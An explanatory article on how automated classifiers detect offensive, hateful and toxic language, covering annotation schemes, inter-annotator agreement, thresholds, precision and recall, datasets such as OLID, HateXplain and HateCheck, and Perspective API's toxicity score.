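# Detecting offensive, impolite and emotional language with automated classifiers

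## How text classifiers get their labels

An automated text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category. Online platforms use classifiers to find posts, comments and messages that are offensive, hateful, toxic or rude, or whose writers seem angry or distressed. Depending on the label, the platform may delete the post, show it to fewer people, pass it to a human moderator or offer the writer help. Until recently, engineers trained almost all of these classifiers on thousands of hand-labelled examples. Large language models, which can apply a written definition without that training, are now taking over part of the work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions early tests suggesting that they can spot rule-breaking on Facebook and Instagram better than the older models.

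With either kind of system, people have to decide what counts as offensive before a machine can look for it. In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), an analysis of 110 million messages from the US social network Parler, the open-source toxicity classifier Detoxify gave the comment "Catch them and throw them all in prison" a score of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score depends on many human decisions, and acting on the comment would require several more.

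### From a notion to a construct

The everyday meaning of "offensive" is loose, so measuring it requires a construct, an explicit definition of what counts as offensive and what doesn't. The term "construct" comes from the social sciences, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought it to the study of computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. They point out that researchers can't observe a construct such as socioeconomic status directly and have to infer it from things like income. They argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair software come from a mismatch between the construct and the procedure used to measure it. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, and arrests depend on the police as well as on the defendant.

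The label for the Parler comment depends mostly on the construct being measured. Hate speech is an attack on people because of a characteristic such as race or religion, so deciding whether the comment qualifies requires knowing who "they" are, which is unclear from the comment alone. Their identity matters much less for deciding whether the comment is rude.

"Offensive" in ordinary use also runs together tone, target and feeling, which can vary independently. Four invented sentences, which will serve as test cases from here on, pull them apart:

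| Sentence | Tone | Target | Feeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "That was bloody brilliant" | A swear word | Nobody | Delight |
| "With respect, people of your faith do not belong here" | Courteous on the surface | A religious group, including the person addressed | None stated |
| "I am furious about how the nurses treated my mother" | Plain, without insult | The conduct of particular nurses | Anger, named outright |
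| "Please do not remove warnings" | A command that opens with "please" | Nobody | None stated |

Some researchers have built this separation into their labels. *When a Language Question Is at Stake* (2023) labels wording and sense separately, so an annotator can mark a tweet as offensive language with a neutral sense, or as neutral language with an offensive sense. The first two test sentences are cases like these.

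Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should write down a definition of the concept before building anything, partly because users, policymakers and members of the groups concerned can debate a definition but hardly a trained model. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets for detecting hate speech and related abuse, and found that 23 had no definition, 71 borrowed one and 41 supplied their own. Where a definition exists, it is usually the instruction sheet for labellers. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) observes that researchers write these sheets to get labels consistent enough for training, not to settle what the concept is.

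### From a construct to labels

A construct's operationalisation is the procedure for turning it into labels. It consists of the instructions, the answer options, the annotators (the people who read and label the texts) and a rule for combining their answers. An operationalisation can be very crude. The Parler researchers counted any message as hate speech if it contained a slur from a list. This method is fast and anyone can repeat it, but it would miss a message like "With respect, people of your faith do not belong here".

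Most dataset builders first choose text and then have annotators label it. Random posts contain little abuse, so the builders of 73 of the 135 datasets found posts by searching for keywords, according to Wang and colleagues. For 78 of the datasets, the builders provided no demographic information about the annotators.

The layout of the screen affects how annotators label text. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 US crowdworkers to five versions of a labelling task that used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions. Annotators who saw "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" together on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who went through all their tweets for hate speech first, and then again for offensive language, marked 33.5%. The share marked as offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. Because the assignment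 was random, differences between the annotators themselves are unlikely to explain these gaps.

### Agreement beyond chance

Dataset builders usually check their labels by asking how often annotators agree. The raw percentage flatters them. Suppose two annotators read 100 comments, each calls 15 offensive, and they give the same answer on 90. Since each of them says "not offensive" 85% of the time, they would often coincide even if they answered at random. Both would say "not offensive" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of comments and "offensive" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so luck alone would produce 74.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond luck and divides it by the most that was possible beyond luck:

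kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The lower figure is fair here because at least one of the two annotators marked 20 comments as offensive, but both marked only 10 of them. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle any number of annotators, texts that some annotators skipped, and ratings on a scale, where small disagreements count less than large ones.

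Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the default moderation of the social network Bluesky in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, and two of them sorted 2,000 posts into safe and unsafe. They agreed on 91.35% of the posts, hardly more than the pair above, but their kappa was higher, at 0.80. About 43% of their posts were unsafe, and when the two answers are nearly balanced, less agreement is expected by chance.

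Agreement between annotators of abusive language varies widely across datasets. *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language* (Seemann, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 64 datasets in which agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.982 down to an alpha of 0.18. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, the most common answers under any two task designs agreed with an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. The team then trained a separate model on each design's labels, and these models agreed more closely, at 0.75 to 0.84. Training seems to average out some of the noise in individual answers, but the models still differed even though they learned from the same tweets.

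High agreement between labels does not mean they are correct. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven large language models label the same 3,000 tweets. When a model repeated an identical task, the median kappa between runs was 0.91. It fell to 0.76 when the researchers changed the task design, for instance by showing six tweets at once. Median kappa between the models and the human majority was 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% depending on the model and the design. Repeating one prompt with one model would have shown high agreement but not this variation.

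### From labels to a score and an action

Suppose three annotators read the prison comment and two of them label it "offensive". Most dataset builders keep only one label per text. Among the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 48 used the label with the most votes. The builders of 27 others called in additional annotators, and those of nine threw out texts on which people disagreed. Under majority rule, the prison comment is labelled "offensive", just as if all three annotators had agreed, although there are ways to record the split.

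Engineers then train a model on many thousands of such labeled texts, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model can then score texts no annotator has seen. Detoxify gave "[Name] is a lyin POS!" a score of 0.84, "Time to boycott Amazon" 0.10, and the prison comment 0.51.

The meaning of 0.51 is unclear because the Parler study describes the score both as the probability that a message is toxic and as its degree of toxicity. These are different quantities, since a reader can be quite certain that a comment is mildly rude. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's Perspective API, the best-known toxicity scorer, and concluded that its scores correspond neither to severity nor to the share of annotators who would object. The paper argues that the same is true of toxicity scores in general.

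To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as belonging to the category. The prison comment counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, a value researchers have used with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked the threshold ad hoc and did not report it. A platform can also set two thresholds, deleting texts that score above the higher one and sending those that score between the two to human review. The prison comment would then reach a moderator, who could read the thread to find out who "they" are.

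Bluesky's published code sends each image to a commercial classifier and applies the label "self-harm" if the image's self-harm score is 0.96 or more. Each label has a default action, which users can change. By default, Bluesky hides posts labelled "rude" and puts a warning in front of those labelled "intolerant". Human moderators apply these two labels, and Singh and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant", compared with a few seconds for pornography.

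### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a text that a classifier flags although it does not fit the definition. A false negative fits the definition and goes unflagged. Two ratios summarise them:

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really fit: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- Recall is the share of fitting texts that the classifier flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).

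Raising a classifier's threshold usually improves precision, and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Meta estimated that one to two in every ten of its enforcement actions in December 2024 may have been mistakes. In early 2025, it responded in part by raising the thresholds of its automated systems.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. One model in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reached 72.3% precision but only 6.1% recall on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. The ordinary average of the two is 39%, while the F1 is 11%. When there are several categories, researchers often report macro-F1, which *Case as Judge* (2026) describes as the plain average of the F1 for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

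### When violations are rare

A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 posts, 1% of which break its rules. Its classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks the rules | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Does not | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged posts, or 15%, break the rules. If the platform deletes whatever the classifier flags, it deletes more than five harmless posts for every harmful one. If it sends them to moderators instead, the classifier is a useful filter, because moderators can find 90% of the violations by reading 6% of the posts.

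Precision depends as much on the proportion of violations in the test set as on the classifier. When 30% of the texts are violations, about the rate of hate speech among the tweets Kern's annotators labelled, the classifier's precision is 89%. Keyword searches produce test sets like this, so a high published precision is a poor guide to how a classifier would perform on a live platform.

Real rates of abusive content can be lower than 1%. Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in early 2025. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculated for Pinterest that if one item in a thousand violates a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They add that the false positives their experts reviewed were rarely innocent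 and mostly came close to violating the policy, which makes the result somewhat less serious.

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts that a classifier gets right, doesn't reveal this problem. The imaginary classifier is 95% accurate, while one that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. The choice of measure has legal consequences because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes interpreting "accuracy" as precision and recall.

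The same record can look good or bad depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrong removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Since people posted hundreds of billions of items, that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was wrong. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff estimate this figure by re-reading a sample of the content the company acted on, whether software or a reviewer made the original decision.

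Such a sample cannot be used to measure recall, because it leaves out everything the platform missed. Measuring recall requires reading randomly chosen posts. Singh and colleagues read 1,000 from Bluesky and judged 27 unsafe, of which the moderation service had labelled six, a recall of 22%. With so few unsafe posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. All six labelled posts were among the ten of the kinds that software labels, mostly sexual or graphic images. The other 17 were of the kinds that Bluesky leaves to human moderators, which include rudeness, intolerance and threats, and none had been labelled.

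## Offensive language and hate speech as labels

Whether a flagged post counts as a mistake depends on how the checker defines offensive language, and researchers define it in many ways. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) found 47 different labels across 69 datasets.

### Three readings of "offensive"

Part of the difficulty is that "offensive" has several meanings. It can mean that a remark hurts or annoys someone who hears it, that it breaks the norms of the setting even if nobody minds, or that it contains a swear word or slur.

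"That was bloody brilliant" is offensive if only the words matter. It breaks a norm in a courtroom but not in a pub, and it would hurt hardly anyone. "I am furious about how the nurses treated my mother" contains no offensive words and breaks no obvious norm, but one of the nurses might well feel hurt.

Each reading also calls for different evidence. To measure reactions, researchers would have to ask the people who heard the remark, and their reactions will differ. To measure broken norms, researchers would have to decide whose norms count. To detect offensive words, they need only a list, which probably explains some of this reading's appeal.

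### OLID: offensive, targeted, and at whom

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which consists of 14,100 English tweets. Annotators answered up to three questions about each tweet:

- Level A: is it offensive? It is if it contains "any form of non-acceptable language (profanity) or a targeted offense", whether veiled or direct.
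- Level B: if it is offensive, does it insult or threaten a target, or is it swearing that attacks nobody?
- Level C: if there is a target, is it an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation or an event?

The annotators marked 4,640 tweets, about a third, as offensive. Of these, 2,507 attack an individual, 1,152 a group and 430 something else, while 551 attack nobody. These shares are poor estimates for Twitter as a whole, because the team searched for phrases that often occur in offensive tweets, such as "she is" and "gun control", and aimed for about 30% offensive content.

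Level A mixes two of the readings. "Non-acceptable" refers to a norm, but the bracket after it equates unacceptable language with profanity, so in practice a swear word is enough for the label "offensive". One of the team's examples, "IM FREEEEE!!!! WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY FUCKING LIFE", is labelled "offensive" and "untargeted".

OLID has no label for hate speech, although the group class at level C comes close. Members of a group can share an ethnicity, a gender, a religion, a political affiliation or any "other common characteristic". Zampieri and colleagues write that many attacks on groups correspond to what people commonly call hate speech. *SOLID* (2020), which introduces a larger successor dataset, drops the word "many" and describes the class simply as hate speech against a group. This goes too far, because one of OLID's own examples of an attack on a group is a tweet with the question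 "What is wrong with these idiots?", and nothing in it suggests that the people being insulted share a race or a religion.

The team reported a kappa of 0.83 for level A, but it comes from a trial on 21 tweets. In the full dataset, the first two annotators agreed at all three levels only about 60% of the time, and a third annotator resolved the disagreements.

### The same tweets, relabelled for abuse

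In *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) found that 2,901 of the 4,400 tweets labelled offensive in OLID's training set contained a profanity or a slur. They also wrote a program that flagged any tweet containing one of 861 listed terms. Its macro-F1 on OLID's test set was 0.72, compared with 0.83 for the best system in a 2019 competition on the same data. A word list can therefore reproduce much of OLID's "offensive" label.

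The researchers then relabelled the tweets for a narrower category, abusive language, which they define as hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend others. The label depends on what the speaker is doing with the words, so swearing that attacks nobody is not abusive, and neither is a tweet that quotes abuse without endorsing it. Abuse can be explicit, with visible signs such as an insult, or implicit, as in "Wonder how many children he molested".

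Under this definition, 2,023 of the 4,400 tweets were labelled explicitly abusive, 726 implicitly abusive and 1,651 (38%) not abusive. OLID's annotators had marked 1,321 of those 1,651 as targeted and only 330 as untargeted, so most were probably not just harmless swearing. The rule about quotations may explain some of the targeted ones. Another rule was to choose "not abusive" whenever a tweet couldn't be understood without its context. "I miss you bitch!!" got this label because the annotators couldn't tell whether it was a threat or ordinary talk between friends. The label therefore covers both harmless tweets and tweets that the annotators couldn't judge.

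The two teams also disagreed about whether some tweets had a target. Caselli and colleagues' scheme requires abuse to have a target, yet they found abuse in 194 of the tweets that OLID lists as untargeted. Their three annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.61 on a sample of 100 tweets, which rose to 0.86 after they discussed their differences and labelled the sample again.

### Hate speech, offensive language or neither

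An older, influential scheme treats hate speech and offensive language as alternatives. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online list of words that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three crowdworkers classified each tweet as "hate speech", "offensive but not hate speech" or "neither", which produced 24,802 labelled tweets.

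The paper defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is intended to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. Crowdworkers were told to consider context and not to label a tweet as hate speech just because it contained a particular word, however offensive. But the paper doesn't define "offensive", so the label covers whatever offends without being hateful, and each crowdworker could judge that by personal reaction, social norms or vocabulary.

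By majority vote, the workers labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech, 76% offensive and 17% neither. They unanimously labelled only 1.3% of the tweets hate speech. The scheme has no fixed label for profanity that attacks nobody. Such profanity can be labelled "offensive" or "neither", and the workers occasionally labelled it hate speech, as with a tweet that used a sexist swear word to complain about curiosity. The researchers suspect that the workers thought Curiosity was a person.

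The workers also tended to label racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as only offensive. The definition doesn't support this distinction, since women are as much a group as any other. The labels therefore partly reflect the workers' own attitudes, and a model trained on them would learn the same distinction.

Seemann and colleagues describe the guidelines of two competitions, HASOC (English, Hindi and German) and GermEval (German). Both give profanity, meaning unacceptable language that insults nobody, its own class. GermEval's guidelines count an insult as an insult whether or not its target has reported it, so the label doesn't depend on the hearer's reaction. Both competitions also have a simpler yes-or-no task that puts profanity and insults in a single offensive class, similar to OLID's level A.

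### A codebook from 2026

Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, had annotators label 7,388 social media replies, mostly in English and the rest in Danish. Under their codebook, a reply is hateful if it expresses a motivation to degrade, harass or intimidate people "based on political differences or discriminatory views". Accusing someone of being hateful doesn't count unless the accusation also degrades them. Swearing that attacks nobody falls outside this definition, but the codebook also describes slurs and "highly uncivil language" as frequent signs of hate, so an annotator might still label such swearing hateful.

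The 2026 codebook's definition of hateful mentions political differences, so it covers "FUCK liberals. Forever.", a tweet from OLID that Caselli's team labelled explicitly abusive. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a study of automated moderation, restricts hate speech to attacks on grounds such as race, religion, gender or disability, which excludes the tweet. Two recent and carefully worded definitions therefore classify one of the most common kinds of hostility online in opposite ways.

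Unlike Caselli's rules and the definition in *To Jev or Not?*, the codebook also has an "unclassifiable" option, which records that a text was unclear. The annotators used it for 6.4% of the replies. It would suit the prison comment from Parler, whose target is unclear. Under Caselli's rules, the same comment would be "not abusive" for lack of context. Under the definition in *To Jev or Not?*, which includes an instruction not to "invent an unclear target", it would not be hate speech.

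### The four test sentences

The table below applies the written definitions to the four test sentences. Actual annotators might answer differently.

| Sentence | OLID | Abuse relabelling | Hate / offensive / neither | 2026 codebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "That was bloody brilliant" | Offensive, untargeted | Not abusive | Offensive or neither | Not hateful |
| "With respect, people of your faith do not belong here" | Offensive, targeted at a group | Implicitly abusive | Hate speech, if the annotator sees an intent to humiliate | Hateful |
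| "I am furious about how the nurses treated my mother" | Not offensive | Not abusive | Neither | Not hateful |
| "Please do not remove warnings" | Not offensive | Not abusive | Neither | Not hateful |

The sentence about faith is the only one that all four schemes would probably cover, but this kind of sentence is also the easiest to miss in practice. Davidson and colleagues found that the hateful tweets their classifier had labelled "neither" tended to contain no slurs or curse words. The definition in *To Jev or Not?* applies most directly to the sentence about faith, because it lists "identity-based exclusion" as a form of attack.

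None of the four schemes flags the complaint about the nurses, although it may be the sentence most likely to upset the people it describes. None is based on how a hearer would react. Google's Jigsaw unit comes closer with its definition of toxicity, which depends on whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion.

### How firm is the line between hateful and offensive?

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) uses Davidson's three classes but renames "neither" as "normal". Three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a far-right social network with little moderation. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.46. The analysis excludes 919 posts on which all three workers chose different labels. Of the rest, 5,935 were labelled hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal.

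Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, went back to the individual answers. The workers were not unanimous on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, the rate of disagreement depended on the majority label:

| Majority label | Posts | Posts with disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive | 548 | 67.9% |
| Hateful | 594 | 50.5% |
| Normal | 782 | 35.5% |

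"Offensive" is the middle category, and some extra disagreement in the middle would appear on almost any three-step scale. A worker who is a little stricter than the others will call an offensive post hateful, and one who is a little more lenient will call it normal. The disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people can't tell offensive posts from hateful ones.

In 405 (42.6%) of the 950 test posts with disagreement, workers were divided between "hateful" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal". The paper treats this as evidence that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between those two labels. The concentration is real but moderate. With three-way splits removed, only three pairs of labels are possible, so an even spread would put about 33% of the posts on each pair. In the other 545 posts, at least one worker chose "normal". The evidence is stronger for posts that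 most workers found objectionable. The majority called 672 of the disputed posts hateful or offensive, and in 60% of these, workers disagreed only about which of the two labels applied.

Workers may have disagreed because they drew the line between offensive and hateful posts in different places, or because some of them misread the posts. The HateXplain dataset can help distinguish these explanations because its workers highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of workers in which one had labelled a post hateful and the other had labelled the same post offensive. In 58.2% of these pairs, the words both workers highlighted made up at least half of all the words either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The researchers conclude that the workers in these pairs mostly saw the same evidence and judged it differently.

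This makes careless reading less likely but can't rule it out. Two workers who skim a post for slurs will highlight the same slur, and Davidson's team suspected some of its own crowdworkers of skimming like this. There is also direct evidence of labelling errors in HateXplain. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a review of 597 test posts on which a model had disagreed with the official label. Two researchers judged 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about an identity group. Because the two reviewed only these disagreements, the share of bad labels in the whole dataset is surely lower than the 56% they found. If their judgements were right, at least 17% of the 1,922 posts in the test sample have bad labels.

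Three workers labelled each post, and the data include no information about who they were. It is therefore impossible to tell whether a two-to-one split reflects a stable difference in standards or a momentary slip, or whether a clearer definition would have led the workers to agree.

Disagreement among workers also affects the models trained on their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model that researchers adapt to a task with labelled examples, on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of the unanimous posts but only 58% of the disputed ones. Training on soft labels, which record the share of workers who chose each answer, made little difference. A version that modelled each worker separately and averaged the results did slightly worse on disputed posts, at 55%, but was less confident in its errors at the boundary. The low accuracy on disputed posts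 is partly due to the measure itself, because one of the three workers had rejected the answer that counts as correct.

### Changing the definition or the dataset

Korre (2025), in *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, came close to isolating the effect of a definition on how people label texts. Crowdworkers relabelled texts from existing collections labelled for hate speech, offensiveness, aggression and toxicity, using five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, or any of these. The instructions contained the same examples each time, and only the term and its definition changed. Korre repeated the procedure five times with new texts.

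Agreement was generally low and varied between repetitions. It varied least for "toxic" and for the catch-all definition, but even there alpha stayed below 0.5. Judging texts by the construct they were originally labelled for didn't help much. Texts from Davidson's hate speech data, for instance, got more consistent labels when workers judged them for toxicity than for hate. Classifiers could also reach higher accuracy when Korre tested them against the broader definitions. However, different workers may have labelled different batches, so some of these differences could come from the workers rather than the definitions.

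*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports a smaller exercise with a similar result. Five researchers relabelled 100 texts from each of three toxicity datasets under a strict reading, a relaxed reading and one in which they inferred which group the writer belonged to or was addressing. The majority labels changed with the reading, and they did not fully match the original labels under any of the three.

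The experiment by Caselli and colleagues is cleaner in one respect, because the training tweets were identical and only the labels differed. They trained BERT once on OLID's offensive labels and once on their own abuse labels, then tested both versions on HatEval, a dataset of hate speech against women and immigrants. Macro-F1 was 0.53 with the offensive labels and 0.59 with the abuse labels. Most of the gain came from fewer false positives. The share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged fell from about 60% to about 33%, but recall for hate speech also fell, from 71% to 51%. These figures are averages over runs that varied a good deal, but they illustrate how a model trained on a narrower concept flags less harmless speech and also misses more hate speech.

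Most cross-dataset tests change more than the labels. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, which is in English, and tested it on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. They measured the drop in macro-F1 on the English part and the additional drop on the French and Arabic parts. Switching datasets lowered macro-F1 much more than switching languages did. They also cite earlier work in which moving between four English datasets lowered macro-F1 by 2 to 30 points.

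Differences in the data, as well as in the definitions, explain some of this. In OLID's test set 72% of the tweets are not offensive, compared with 12% in the English part of MLMA that Ren's team used for testing. MLMA's creators searched for words about identity, so the dataset has hardly any swearing without a target, and Ren's team had to leave OLID's level B out of the comparison. Sometimes the problem is that too few people wrote the posts. Seemann and colleagues cite a study of a well-known Twitter dataset in which a single user had written 96% of the racist posts. A model can do well on such data by recognising one person's style, and then fail on other data.

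When Ren and colleagues trained on both datasets together, scores rose by 8 to 43 points on MLMA and fell by 3 to 4 points on OLID. But combining datasets requires deciding which labels are equivalent, and researchers decide differently. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges HateXplain's "hateful" and "offensive" posts into a single "Hate" class and acknowledges that this is a simplification. The merger raises the share of posts labeled as hate in HateXplain from 31% to 59%. Other researchers have counted every merely offensive tweet in Davidson's data as non-hateful. Two models described as hate speech classifiers may therefore have been trained with opposite labels for the same kind of post.

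Giving a model a definition can also change how it labels text. *To Jev or Not?* reports that when various models were given its definition, their agreement with existing labels changed by between -8.3 and +23.6 points of macro-F1. The paper notes that no dataset's annotators had worked from this definition, so the scores don't measure whether the models applied it correctly.

### HateCheck: testing the line with contrasts

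A single score on a test set doesn't show which distinctions a classifier has learned. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a set of 3,728 short English texts to test for these distinctions. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Their list of protected characteristics includes age, disability, race, religion and sex. To find out where moderation goes wrong, they interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier research.

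Of the 29 tests, 18 contain different forms of hate and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hate on the surface. The team wrote each harmless text as a contrast to a hateful one, changing as little as possible. Many of the texts come from templates in which [IDENTITY] stands for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people.

| Distinction | Hateful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
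| Slur used or reclaimed | "You are just a [SLUR] to me." | A speaker proudly applies a slur for their own group to themselves |
| Hate expressed or quoted to condemn it | "[IDENTITY] are scum." | "Statements like '[IDENTITY] are scum' are deeply hurtful." |
| Hate expressed or answered | "[IDENTITY] are disgusting." | "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." |
| Profanity with or without a target | "These [IDENTITY] should shut the f*ck up once and for all." | "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here." |
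| Protected or unprotected group | "[IDENTITY] are a pest." | "Artists are parasites to our society." |

The test results have to be read together, because a classifier that flagged every slur would get all the hateful uses right and all the reclaimed ones wrong. When the team tested Perspective in December 2020, it correctly classified 66% of the hateful slurs but only 28% of the reclaimed ones and 16% of the texts that quoted hate to condemn it. It was right about 98% of the harmless profanity, so it evidently relied on more than a list of swear words. SiftNinja, another commercial product, did well on most of the tests of harmless text because it hardly ever flagged anything, and it caught only 9% of the hateful texts.

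A poor result on HateCheck can also mean that the classifier has learned a different concept. A classifier that applied OLID's definition correctly would flag both the harmless profanity and the remark about artists, and both flags would be errors under HateCheck's definition.

The annotators who checked the HateCheck texts agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93, while HateXplain's crowdworkers reached an alpha of 0.46 on real posts. HateCheck's agreement is high by design. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful, and they dropped texts on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label. HateCheck therefore tests whether a classifier handles clear cases, unlike most of the disputed posts in HateXplain. Its texts also have no surrounding conversation, so a reader has to recognise a reclaimed slur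 from the sentence alone. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the method to ten languages, omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

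## Toxicity as a score

The schemes compared so far classify a text by its words or by what its writer is doing with them, whereas toxicity is supposed to capture a comment's effect on its readers. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Jigsaw built this concept into Perspective API, a web service that it launched in 2017 and will switch off on 31 December 2026. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

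### How one definition became the standard

The second half of the definition goes back to the project's origins. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's researchers and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign meant to silence them. The researchers concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. They also pointed to a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. On this view, moderation protects speech because it keeps people in discussions they would otherwise leave.

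At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to help moderate comments. It was also widely used in research. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. In 83 of them, researchers used Perspective as a baseline to compare other classifiers with. In another 140, they used it as a tool to measure online discussion (50 papers), filter training text for language models (29) or evaluate language models (61). The remaining 18 were critiques. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's popularity reinforced itself, because once benchmarks relied on it, researchers who wanted comparable results had to use it too, whether or not it was the best tool.

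### Does toxicity drive people away?

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when toxic posts are hidden. In the study, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension that recorded their activity. After a two-week baseline, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. It hid everything that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, the open-source classifier from the Parler study. (A later summary by one of the researchers, ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), gives the cutoff as 0.2.) Over six weeks, the extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared in this group's browsers, and the average toxicity of what they saw was 73% lower than in the control group.

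When toxic content was hidden, users spent 1.3 minutes less on Facebook per day, a drop of 9.2%. This suggests that toxicity does not mainly drive people away. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. The same users spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other websites, mostly social media such as Reddit.

Curiosity may be part of the reason. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They didn't necessarily enjoy the posts. Some evidence suggested that people wanted more money to read posts like a hateful one than posts like a similar neutral one, though swearing made no such difference. The researchers give the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the replies.

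Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed of a TikTok-like platform in India with randomly chosen posts, in an experiment with 8 million users. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and use of the platform by 35%, but the random feed was also worse at finding videos people liked, which makes the drop in use harder to interpret. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a Bluesky study in which a redesigned feed reduced toxic content without causing users to leave. The effect on engagement therefore seems to depend on how a platform reduces toxicity.

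None of this refutes Jigsaw's premise outright, since Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team measured time on a platform, and a user can leave one discussion without leaving the platform. An average over all readers also reveals little about the people a comment attacks, who are few but were Jigsaw's starting point. They may well leave while onlookers gather. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, cite a study of 57 million Wikipedia comments which found that toxic comments to volunteer editors could substantially reduce productivity. But the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team does undermine the idea that a toxic comment has one typical effect. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the reader, so a definition based on it can't describe a property of the text alone.

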